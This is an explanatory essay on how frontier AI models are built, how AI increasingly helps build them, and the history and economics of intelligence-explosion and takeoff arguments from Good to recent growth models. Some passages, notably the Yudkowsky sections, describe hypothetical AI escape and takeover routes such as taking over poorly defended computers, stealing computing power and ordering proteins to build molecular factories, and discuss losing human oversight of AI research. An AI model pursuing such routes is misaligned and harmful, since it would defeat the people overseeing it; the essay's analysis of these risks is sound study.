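# Why AI researchers warn about AI-assisted development of frontier models, and how this differs from the worry about fast takeoff

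## How frontier models are built, and what it means for AI to help build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write text and code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build most of these models. For most of the history of AI, people carried out every step of that work. Since about 2025 the companies have been handing a growing share of it to their own models, and in 2026 researchers at all four publicly warned about where this could lead. Their warnings are easy to confuse with an older worry, that AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone has time to react. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the models are built.

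### From raw data to a released model

A frontier model is a neural network, in effect a very large collection of numbers called "weights". Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs improve, so nobody writes the model line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a series of stages, though in practice they overlap and repeat.

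Before training starts, developers collect text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material and put the rest into a form a model can learn from.

The next stage is pretraining. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, typically by predicting the next piece of a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of general information but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

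Much of the remaining training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and the training algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward is based on which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests. No person then has to look at each attempt, so the model can practise on an enormous scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later phase of training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from size alone.

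Developers alternate training with evaluation. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems. In SWE-bench, an example used in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the model gets a real codebase and bug report and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. Good scores often overstate how useful a model will be in messier work. Other evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, and their results can determine what a company does next. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. Under OpenAI's safety framework, that finding called for stronger safeguards.

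Release is the last stage. Developers combine the model with a chat interface, content filters and tools, and either sell access to it or publish the weights for anyone to download. But a company can also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This internal deployment matters to AI-assisted development because a model that outsiders have never seen may already be helping to build its successor.

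### The research around the training run

Researchers spend much of their time looking for changes that would make the next model better, which the stages above leave out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as a labour-intensive process for getting an improvement into one of the company's core models. Someone has to think of the improvement, write evaluations that can detect it, build the software to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour along the way, and merge it into a core training run.

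In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried to list all of these tasks. The title refers to O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch's version covers only the work of a frontier AI company, with over sixty tasks in six phases. Epoch considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing code for experiments would appear in every stage.

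To see how the phases fit together, suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if its reinforcement learning used harder practice problems.

1. Decide: choose whether this idea deserves computing time that three other projects also want.
2. Design: work out a fair test, including which small model to train and what to compare it with.
3. Build: write the code for the experiment and assemble the practice problems.
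4. Run: watch the training run, notice when it starts to fail and bring it back to a healthy state.
5. Analyse: find out whether the better score came from the harder problems or from some accident, such as test questions that had leaked into the practice set.
6. Communicate: write a memo with the main findings for the people who plan the next core training run.

After the memo, the lab must decide whether to try the method on a much larger model. Large experiments can be expensive, and results from a small model do not always carry over to a big one. People in the field say such choices depend on "research taste", the skill of picking problems, experiments and results worth pursuing. Researchers disagree about how soon AI will have it, so Epoch split the tasks that call for taste more finely.

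Speeding up one phase can save less time than one might expect. If an idea takes ten days to go from the first decision to the memo, and five of those days are spent writing code, an AI system that writes the code instantly still leaves a total of five days, however good its code is.

### Labour, computing power, data and efficiency

Progress depends on three main inputs. One is the labour of researchers and engineers, of whom the frontier companies employ thousands. Another is computing power, or "compute", which companies need to train models, run experiments, and run the finished models for customers and their own staff. A chip used for one of these jobs is not available for the others.

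The remaining input is data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly got round this with synthetic (AI-generated) data and with reinforcement learning, which works so well in mathematics and coding because answers can be checked automatically. It is unclear how far that approach extends. In biology, for example, checking a model's answer may require a slow and noisy experiment.

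AI research agents make two of these inputs harder to separate, because a company that runs a model as a researcher is using computing power to obtain labour.

A company can add more of each input, or it can find ways to get more out of what it has. An algorithmic efficiency gain is an improvement in method that lets developers reach the same result with less computation. Suppose training a model to a certain level takes 16,000 chips running for 90 days. If researchers find a training method that needs half the computation, 8,000 chips can do the job in the same 90 days. Chan, Winter and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, the model that first needed 16,000 chips would need 4,000 after nine months and 1,000 after eighteen. Efficiency would rise a little more than sixfold in a year.

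When training becomes more efficient, developers usually keep using all their chips instead of cutting back. If the company keeps all 16,000 chips running, after eighteen months it can train a model that would have required 256,000 chips with the old methods. This arithmetic is simplified, because some improvements help large models far more than small ones, so the gain varies with scale.

Researchers can make a model more efficient to run as well as more efficient to train. If they halve the computation a finished model needs per task, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If those copies are doing research, the company has doubled its automated workforce without buying more chips. It can also start using a software improvement like this almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

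### A tool, an agent and a system that runs the whole cycle

"AI-assisted development" covers any use of AI in this work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from a model that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every part of the process. This section distinguishes three points along that range.

At the low end, AI is a tool. Anthropic says that between 2023 and 2025 its staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they then copied into a text editor. A person chose each step and could read each line before using it. This is roughly a 1 or a 2 on the scale that Epoch AI applies to each of its tasks, which runs from 0 for no use of AI to 5 for full autonomy.

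Further along, a person delegates a whole task to an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps and uses tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. It can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again without anyone approving each step. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested settings one by one until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

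The engineer in that case still chose the problem and could judge whether the fix worked. A similar example is OpenAI's goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached this goal. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

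In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system would run the whole development cycle without human labour. It would choose the questions, design and run the experiments, interpret the results and train a more capable successor, which would then do the same. People also use "RSI" loosely for any progress in that direction. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet reached full RSI and that this outcome was not inevitable. In September, OpenAI, which says it is making progress toward RSI, wrote that it did not yet know how to get all the way to an aligned version safely. An aligned system is one that pursues what its developers and users intend.

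It is hard to say exactly where delegation ends and full RSI begins, because people hand over longer and longer tasks, and their involvement can shrink for a long time before it reaches zero. Task lists are of limited help in finding the boundary. A rating of 5 for monitoring training runs would be little evidence that AI can decide which runs are worth starting. AI systems also might not need to master every task on a list that describes human work. Epoch AI points out that they might not need to write memos to one another, and that they might make progress by routes that look nothing like today's research.

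### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and two separate worries

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it leaves society little time to respond, which can mean anything from days to about a year, depending on the author.

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms, data and code are enough to produce this acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly the same.

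None of these definitions specifies how fast full RSI would be. Training runs can take three months or more. If each generation of AI had to wait for a training run and for scarce chips, AI systems might build their successors at roughly today's pace. Capability could also jump because of a discovery that people made with little help from AI.

The worry about AI-assisted development concerns who does the work of building AI and who can check it, whereas the worry about a fast takeoff concerns how quickly capability rises. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. A company could lose that understanding and control even if its models improved no faster than before.

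## 1951 to 2018: the original arguments for and against a fast takeoff

The worry about fast takeoff is the older of the two. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) lists the remark under a "potentially rapid transition" to machine takeover in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Turing gave little argument for the speed. He said the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, but he did not suggest that they would build better machines.

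### Good's inference

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, added that step in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design an even better one. He said an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people would no longer need to work.

The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Much of that paper is about the brain, because Good expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry and wanted a theory of human thought to help build it. He was in favour of building it soon, and even thought that human survival depended on it. His argument for the explosion goes roughly as follows:

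1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

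Step 3 follows from the first two. The argument depends most on step 4, which Good did not defend. A machine that designs better than people do can improve on what people built, but each improvement might be smaller than the last. Suppose people have a design ability of 100 and build a machine with 110. If each generation then gains half as much as the one before, ability rises to 115, then 117.5, and never reaches 120. If each generation instead gains 10 per cent, the twenty-fifth machine has an ability of about 1,080.

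In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as the open question in Good's argument. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, whose "proportionality thesis" is that, within a certain class of systems, a given increase in a system's intelligence equally increases the intelligence of the systems it can design.

Even with that premise, Good's argument does not establish how fast the explosion would be. Twenty-five generations would take more than twelve years at six months each, but less than a month at a day each.

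Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out this condition, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints.

### Yudkowsky and the program that rewrites itself

Good left the mechanism vague. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to specify it in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities extremely quickly.

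Yudkowsky's central idea was that the processes that produce improvements have so far hardly improved themselves. Natural selection has produced better animals, but the animals have not made natural selection work better, with rare exceptions such as the evolution of sex. Scientists build on each other's discoveries, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that understood its own code could break this pattern by rewriting the part of itself that does the rewriting. People in this debate call such a starting program a "seed AI".

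Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of the posts, explains the difference with a bond. If you spend the interest each year, your total earnings are y = m × t, where m is the yearly return and t is the number of years. If you buy more bonds with the interest, growth depends on what you already have (dy/dt = m × y), which gives the compound-interest curve y = e^(mt). With m at 0.1, the first formula gives 5 after fifty years and the second gives 148.

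Yudkowsky argued that an AI feeding on its own improvements in this way should either stall quickly or go foom. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. In the comments, one reader pointed out that the compound-interest equation gives steady exponential growth whatever the value of m, so no value of m separates a slow takeoff from a fast one. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call a gentle takeoff unlikely when he had also written that no mathematics could predict the path. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems, because you can estimate how small a gap an asteroid has to pass through to hit the Earth without knowing its exact path.

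The first reader was right about the equation, but a small change produces the split Yudkowsky wanted. Suppose growth depends on y^a instead of y, where a is an exponent that nobody had measured in 2008. If a is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and y reaches infinity on a finite date. But there is more room between these two outcomes than his asteroid comparison implies. With a at 1.05, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before, so capability could grow a thousandfold without looking much like an explosion.

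Yudkowsky also saw ways a slow start could become fast. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make the changes it had planned, but it could take over poorly defended computers on the internet or legally rent many more. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years, and every later improvement would run on all the new hardware. He expected the real jump to come when an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do.

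Yudkowsky expected all of this to happen inside a single system, where the gains would compound. The AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that one could rarely use what another had learned, so he thought it would be far easier for an AI to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to a rival.

An early commenter on *Hard Takeoff* suspected that the code of a working AI would be fairly small and already close to optimal. The mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections, and the AI might understand its own network no better than people understand theirs. Frontier models are much like this, since their abilities are stored in weights that nobody wrote. The commenter added that an AI might still build a better successor, even if it could not improve itself.

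Yudkowsky allowed for a different path, which he thought less likely, in which programmers push an AI that has little insight into its own workings up to average human ability. The models of the 2020s have followed this path more closely than the seed-AI one, because large research staffs have spent years improving them. But he ruled out an AI that people push well past the smartest humans and that still improves only smoothly. It is hard to say whether that prediction has failed, since today's models are far better than most people at some kinds of work and unreliable at others.

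### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson expected AI to be a major event. By Yudkowsky's account, he predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. But he doubted that one small team, or one machine, would get far ahead of everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares his view to the Industrial Revolution, in which various people invented gears, then steam engines, then railways, and each invention gave others something to build on.

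To make the point, Hanson invented a company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it plans to improve them in secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team to do this, and in 1968 he showed an audience of a thousand professionals the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If any group should have taken off, it was this one, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that besides a few key insights, a tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community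 of people who make and use it.

Hanson listed some of the conditions that affect the size of a leader's advantage. The advantage grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and when winning one round helps a competitor win the next. It shrinks when rivals can find out what the leader is doing, or when firms need parts from each other. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he could not see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than teams of people with good tools.

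Engelbart's failure is good evidence that clever tools and a head start are not enough, but it is weaker evidence about machines that replace researchers, because his tools never did any of the research.

Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the improver matter most, the great accelerations should coincide with inventions like writing and science, but Hanson thought they did not. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson also argued that even an AI with full power to alter itself might not be wise enough to make useful changes.

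Yudkowsky responded that he had never meant to derive such predictions, and that he cared about how quickly information improves, which economic output tracks poorly. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that the next change to the improver would cause an acceleration, if past changes had not caused the past ones. Yudkowsky answered that the feedback loop would be of a new kind. That may be true, but it left his theory with little support from the historical record.

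Hanson saw this as a general problem of method. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on nearby cases, where they have plenty of data, before applying them to a distant future. Yudkowsky asked which idea, tested on the animals that lived before human intelligence existed, would have predicted people. Hanson conceded that an observer back then might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction.

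A blogger at Econlib (2013), an economics site, agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible at all. The blogger wrote that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

A 2010 survey found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to turn the debate into a question that evidence might answer. An AI can use its cognitive work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more cognitive work. Yudkowsky asked how much more it could do for each unit it put in, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

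He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

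The neutron level doubled that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6 per cent, came out with a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said that uranium is not intelligent and that he was not arguing from analogy. But the example shows that a loop's speed depends on two things people often confuse, the return from each round and the time a round takes. An AI with excellent returns would still take off slowly if each round had to wait for a new chip factory.

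He then described what the world would look like with low, middling and high returns.

In the "fizzle" scenario, an AI needs exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Suppose its gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work it does, so 1,000 units of work give a gain of 3. If it reinvests that gain, it has 1,003 units, which give a gain of 3.001. Further rounds add almost nothing. Society might build machines as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that they are not worth the cost.

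In the "combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, without Hanson's confirmation. The world economy has behaved this way for decades, growing roughly exponentially as people reinvest what they produce. AIs would do a small but growing part of the world's thinking, and growth would speed up gradually. The disruption would be unprecedented, but people would have some chance to react.

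In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. The AI rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power, without needing to build anything first. Yudkowsky imagined that it would then email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and use the proteins to build its own molecular factories.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to find. He admitted that this argument was "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns how hard it is for evolution to improve brains, and engineers might face quite different difficulties. He left the size of the returns as an open problem, and from 2020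 onwards economists and AI researchers built growth models to estimate it.

### Bostrom's rate equation

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage reviewed the book in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, noting that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it and complaining that Bostrom's ideas were widely mischaracterised.

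Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement to the system requires.

Suppose a team supplies 10 units of effort a month, and raising the system's capability by one point takes 20 units. Capability then rises by half a point a month. Now suppose the system also contributes one unit of effort a month for every point of capability it has. At 10 points it contributes as much as the team, and capability rises by one point a month. Bostrom called this stage the "crossover", after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. At 30 points the total effort is 40 units a month, and capability rises by two points a month if recalcitrance,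 the effort needed per point, has not changed. If recalcitrance has doubled, the rate is only one point a month, the same as at the crossover, and if it has halved, the rate is four points a month.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around human level. A single missing insight might hold up an otherwise finished system, which would jump ahead once someone found that insight. An AI that had learned to read could absorb much of what humanity has written. Developers could also run a successful program on far more computers. Success would attract money and talent, so effort would rise too.

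The equation proves very little. Bostrom could measure recalcitrance only by seeing how much progress a given amount of effort produced, so almost any history would fit. The equation is useful because people who use it have to state what they believe about effort and about recalcitrance. Hanson, for example, could accept the equation and argue that the effort comes from the whole economy.

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long the step from human level to superintelligence would take:

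- A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, so political institutions have time to adapt.
- A moderate takeoff takes months or years. People can respond, but they have little time to work out what is happening or to set up anything new.
- A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, and whatever preparations people made beforehand have to be enough.

He thought a slow takeoff improbable. Other writers define takeoff speeds differently. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum where much of this debate took place, calls a takeoff "soft" if it lasts years or decades. It suggests that an AI might improve this slowly because its learning algorithm is too demanding for the hardware, or because it has to wait for feedback from the real world.

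### Chollet: most intelligence is outside the brain

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He thought its defenders treated intelligence as a property of the brain that could be increased on its own. In his view, a brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. For example, he thought a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days.

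Chollet therefore argued that a better brain helps only as far as its surroundings allow. He observed that people with exceptionally high IQs mostly do not solve exceptional problems, and that a genius born ten thousand years ago would have had little to work with. He thought most human intelligence lies in civilisation's books, tools and institutions. No individual has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves, so Chollet saw no reason to think one machine slightly cleverer than a person could do so. He thought civilisation might manage it, but slowly and with many minds contributing.

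Chollet also argued that self-improving systems already exist without improving explosively. Science, for example, produces knowledge and instruments that make more science possible. The number of scientists grew enormously over the twentieth century, yet he judged that physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Discoveries get harder, researchers need longer training, and larger fields have more trouble coordinating. In his view, these obstacles grow about as quickly as the resources devoted to science, so progress is roughly linear.

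Chollet's argument about brains goes too far. A chimpanzee raised in a house full of books does not become a scientist, so something about the brain must matter a great deal, and a machine that reads everything people have written starts with the same accumulated knowledge they do. His argument from science is better, but it has two weaknesses. Twentieth-century science relied on human brains of a fixed design, and Yudkowsky expected that design to change. Comparing the importance of discoveries in two half-centuries is also largely a matter of taste. Still, Chollet was right that a system can improve one of its parts and then be held back by the others, just as a lab that could write code instantly would still have to wait for its experiments.

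### Christiano: weaker AI comes first

Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, accepted more of the case for an intelligence explosion than Chollet did. His essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) is about what the world would look like before one. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

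At 3 per cent growth a year, roughly the recent rate, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. If output goes from 100 to 200 over four years and then to 400 in the fifth, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If it goes from 100 to 103, 106, 109 and then 218 in successive years, the takeoff is fast, because no complete four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling.

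The word "slow" is misleading, because an economy that doubles within a year would be unlike anything in history, and many people would find even the four years before it alarming. Christiano thought a slow takeoff would make AI matter sooner, because weaker systems would already have transformed the world by the time the powerful system appeared. In a fast takeoff, the world would look fairly normal until shortly before that point.

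His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at some valuable job, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. If that job is AI research, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it, and developers would use the mediocre one. Suppose a system that doubles the speed of research arrives some time before one that multiplies it by ten. By the time the second system exists, research will have been going at twice its old speed for a while, and rivals will have been using similar tools.

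*Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, offers a useful thought experiment for locating the disagreement. If someone dropped a seed AI into the present world, with nothing comparable in existence, even Christiano would probably expect one actor to come out suddenly on top. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about what else would exist when such a system arrived.

Christiano could be wrong if AI is nearly useless for research until it reaches some threshold of ability. Defenders of a fast takeoff often pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are about a quarter the size of ours and who have almost no technology. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology. AI developers do aim for useful systems and sell them along the way, so those systems should become partly useful earlier. This seems persuasive for most economic work but less certain for full automation,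 where a system that does 95 per cent of a job may still have to wait for a person to do the rest.

He concluded that in a slow takeoff, it would be obvious well before any catastrophe that AI was transforming the world, and people would have some time to experiment with different approaches to safety. *Soft-hard takeoff* accepts that the transformation would be obvious but doubts that people would have time for these experiments, since a gradual rise could still end in a sudden jump.

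### Reasoning about machines that did not exist

Neither Turing nor anyone else in this debate had a thinking machine to examine. Even in 2018, no AI system could do an ordinary day of an AI researcher's work. The participants therefore argued by analogy with evolution, economic growth, nuclear reactors and the history of science. Much of their disagreement was about which of these AI would resemble, and more data about any one of them could not have settled that question.

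Most of the arguments also leave out how an AI company works. Good's inference would be the same if a university had built the machine, and Yudkowsky's seed AI needed no customers, training clusters or research staff once it was running. Hanson and Christiano did consider competitors, leaks and the order in which useful products appear, but their arguments about speed do not depend on which employees read an AI's code or who decides whether to start the next training run.

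## 2020 to 2026: modelling AI as a research workforce

Bostrom had no measure of how hard each improvement is, though his equation needed one. Economists who study innovation were starting to measure something similar in other technologies. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared how fast several fields had advanced with how many researchers worked in them. In computer chips, agriculture and drug development, the same rate of progress took more and more people. Doubling the density of chips required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

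These figures support Chollet's point that discoveries get harder, but they also show that the chip industry kept up its pace by hiring. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. A fully automated AI workforce could grow that much in months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency gains. The old question about self-improving machines therefore became whether the supply of automated researchers would grow faster than the difficulty of their work.

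In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a "compute-centric" model of takeoff around this idea. In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks in the economy and in research on chips and software. This provides more computing power and better ways to use it, which lets AI take over more tasks. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He thought there was about an even chance that this would take less than three years.

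Two years later, in "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?", Daniel Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if only software improved. This feedback loop could run much faster because it does not need new chip factories. A simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts when AI has taken over all AI research. It keeps the chips for experiments fixed and lets research labour grow in proportion to software quality.

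### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues wrote mainly to warn policymakers, but the supplement to their paper contains a compact version of the model. It uses an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. One measure of A is algorithmic efficiency, by which A triples when the same results need a third of the computing power.

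The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

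growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate. A company that relies on people therefore has to keep hiring to maintain the same growth rate.

Under full automation, the labour comes from the software. If A measures how cheaply a model of a given ability runs, the number of copies that fit on the same chips is proportional to A. So E = k × A for some constant k, and the equation becomes:

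growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The "returns to research effort", r, is λ divided by β. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

This also fills a gap in Yudkowsky's compound-interest argument. The speed of improvement now depends on A raised to the power 1 + λ − β, the exponent that nobody had measured in 2008. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for this exponent rather than for the ratio. Both have their threshold at 1, but they are different numbers and easy to confuse.

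Ord also points out that the model describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, since the machines become more numerous without necessarily becoming smarter. That could matter a lot, because a vast number of mediocre researchers might never match one genius. But AI systems could work on making themselves smarter whenever that was more useful, so Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound.

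Chan and colleagues also consider a version in which training gets more efficient and each new model is more capable. To keep the same equation, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. They acknowledge that this assumption is questionable, and nobody has good data on it.

### How progress could become ten times faster in 17 months

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the exponents for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

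With these values, doubling software quality doubles the number of AI researchers, who then do 2^1.40, or 2.64, times as much research. But the next proportional improvement becomes 2^1.01, or 2.01, times as hard. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.

Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the estimate for recent gains in training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

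If researchers get in each other's way more, so that λ is 0.80 while β stays at 1.01, then r is 0.79. Each doubling of software quality makes further progress twice as hard but brings only 1.74 times as much research, so each doubling takes about 16 per cent longer than the last.

| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.0 |
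| Fifth | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| All nine together | 17 | 78 |

The same nine doublings take about a year and a half in one case and six and a half years in the other.

The 17-month figure is not solid, because it depends on the difference between λ and β, which r does not determine. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate each exponent well, though they hope the ratio is more reliable.

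### Twenty million researchers

The example above starts from today's pace. But the handover to AI could itself cause a jump, because the automated workforce might be far larger than the human one from the first day. Chan and colleagues estimate its size as follows:

1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.
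2. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is roughly a researcher's working day.
3. Dividing 10^13 by 5 × 10^5 gives 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers.

They allow for a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who do this work now.

This estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's less capable models. It also includes all the chips OpenAI uses to run models, even those that serve paying customers. Still, if only 1 per cent of those chips did research, the central estimate would be 200,000 researchers. The assumption that eight hours on a self-contained test problem is equivalent to an ordinary day of research may be more doubtful.

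After a jump like this, progress could speed up sharply even if r is below 1. In the slower case in the table, with λ at 0.80, if automation suddenly multiplied the research workforce by ten, progress would immediately become 6.3 times as fast. It would then slow with every doubling of software quality, but quality would still double about twelve times in the first two years, compared with about five times at the old pace. Ho and Whitfill similarly caution that r mostly determines what happens in the long run, and that the short run may be more complicated.

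### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90 per cent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two intervals include values below 1, at which the feedback loop dies out, and the third only just excludes them.

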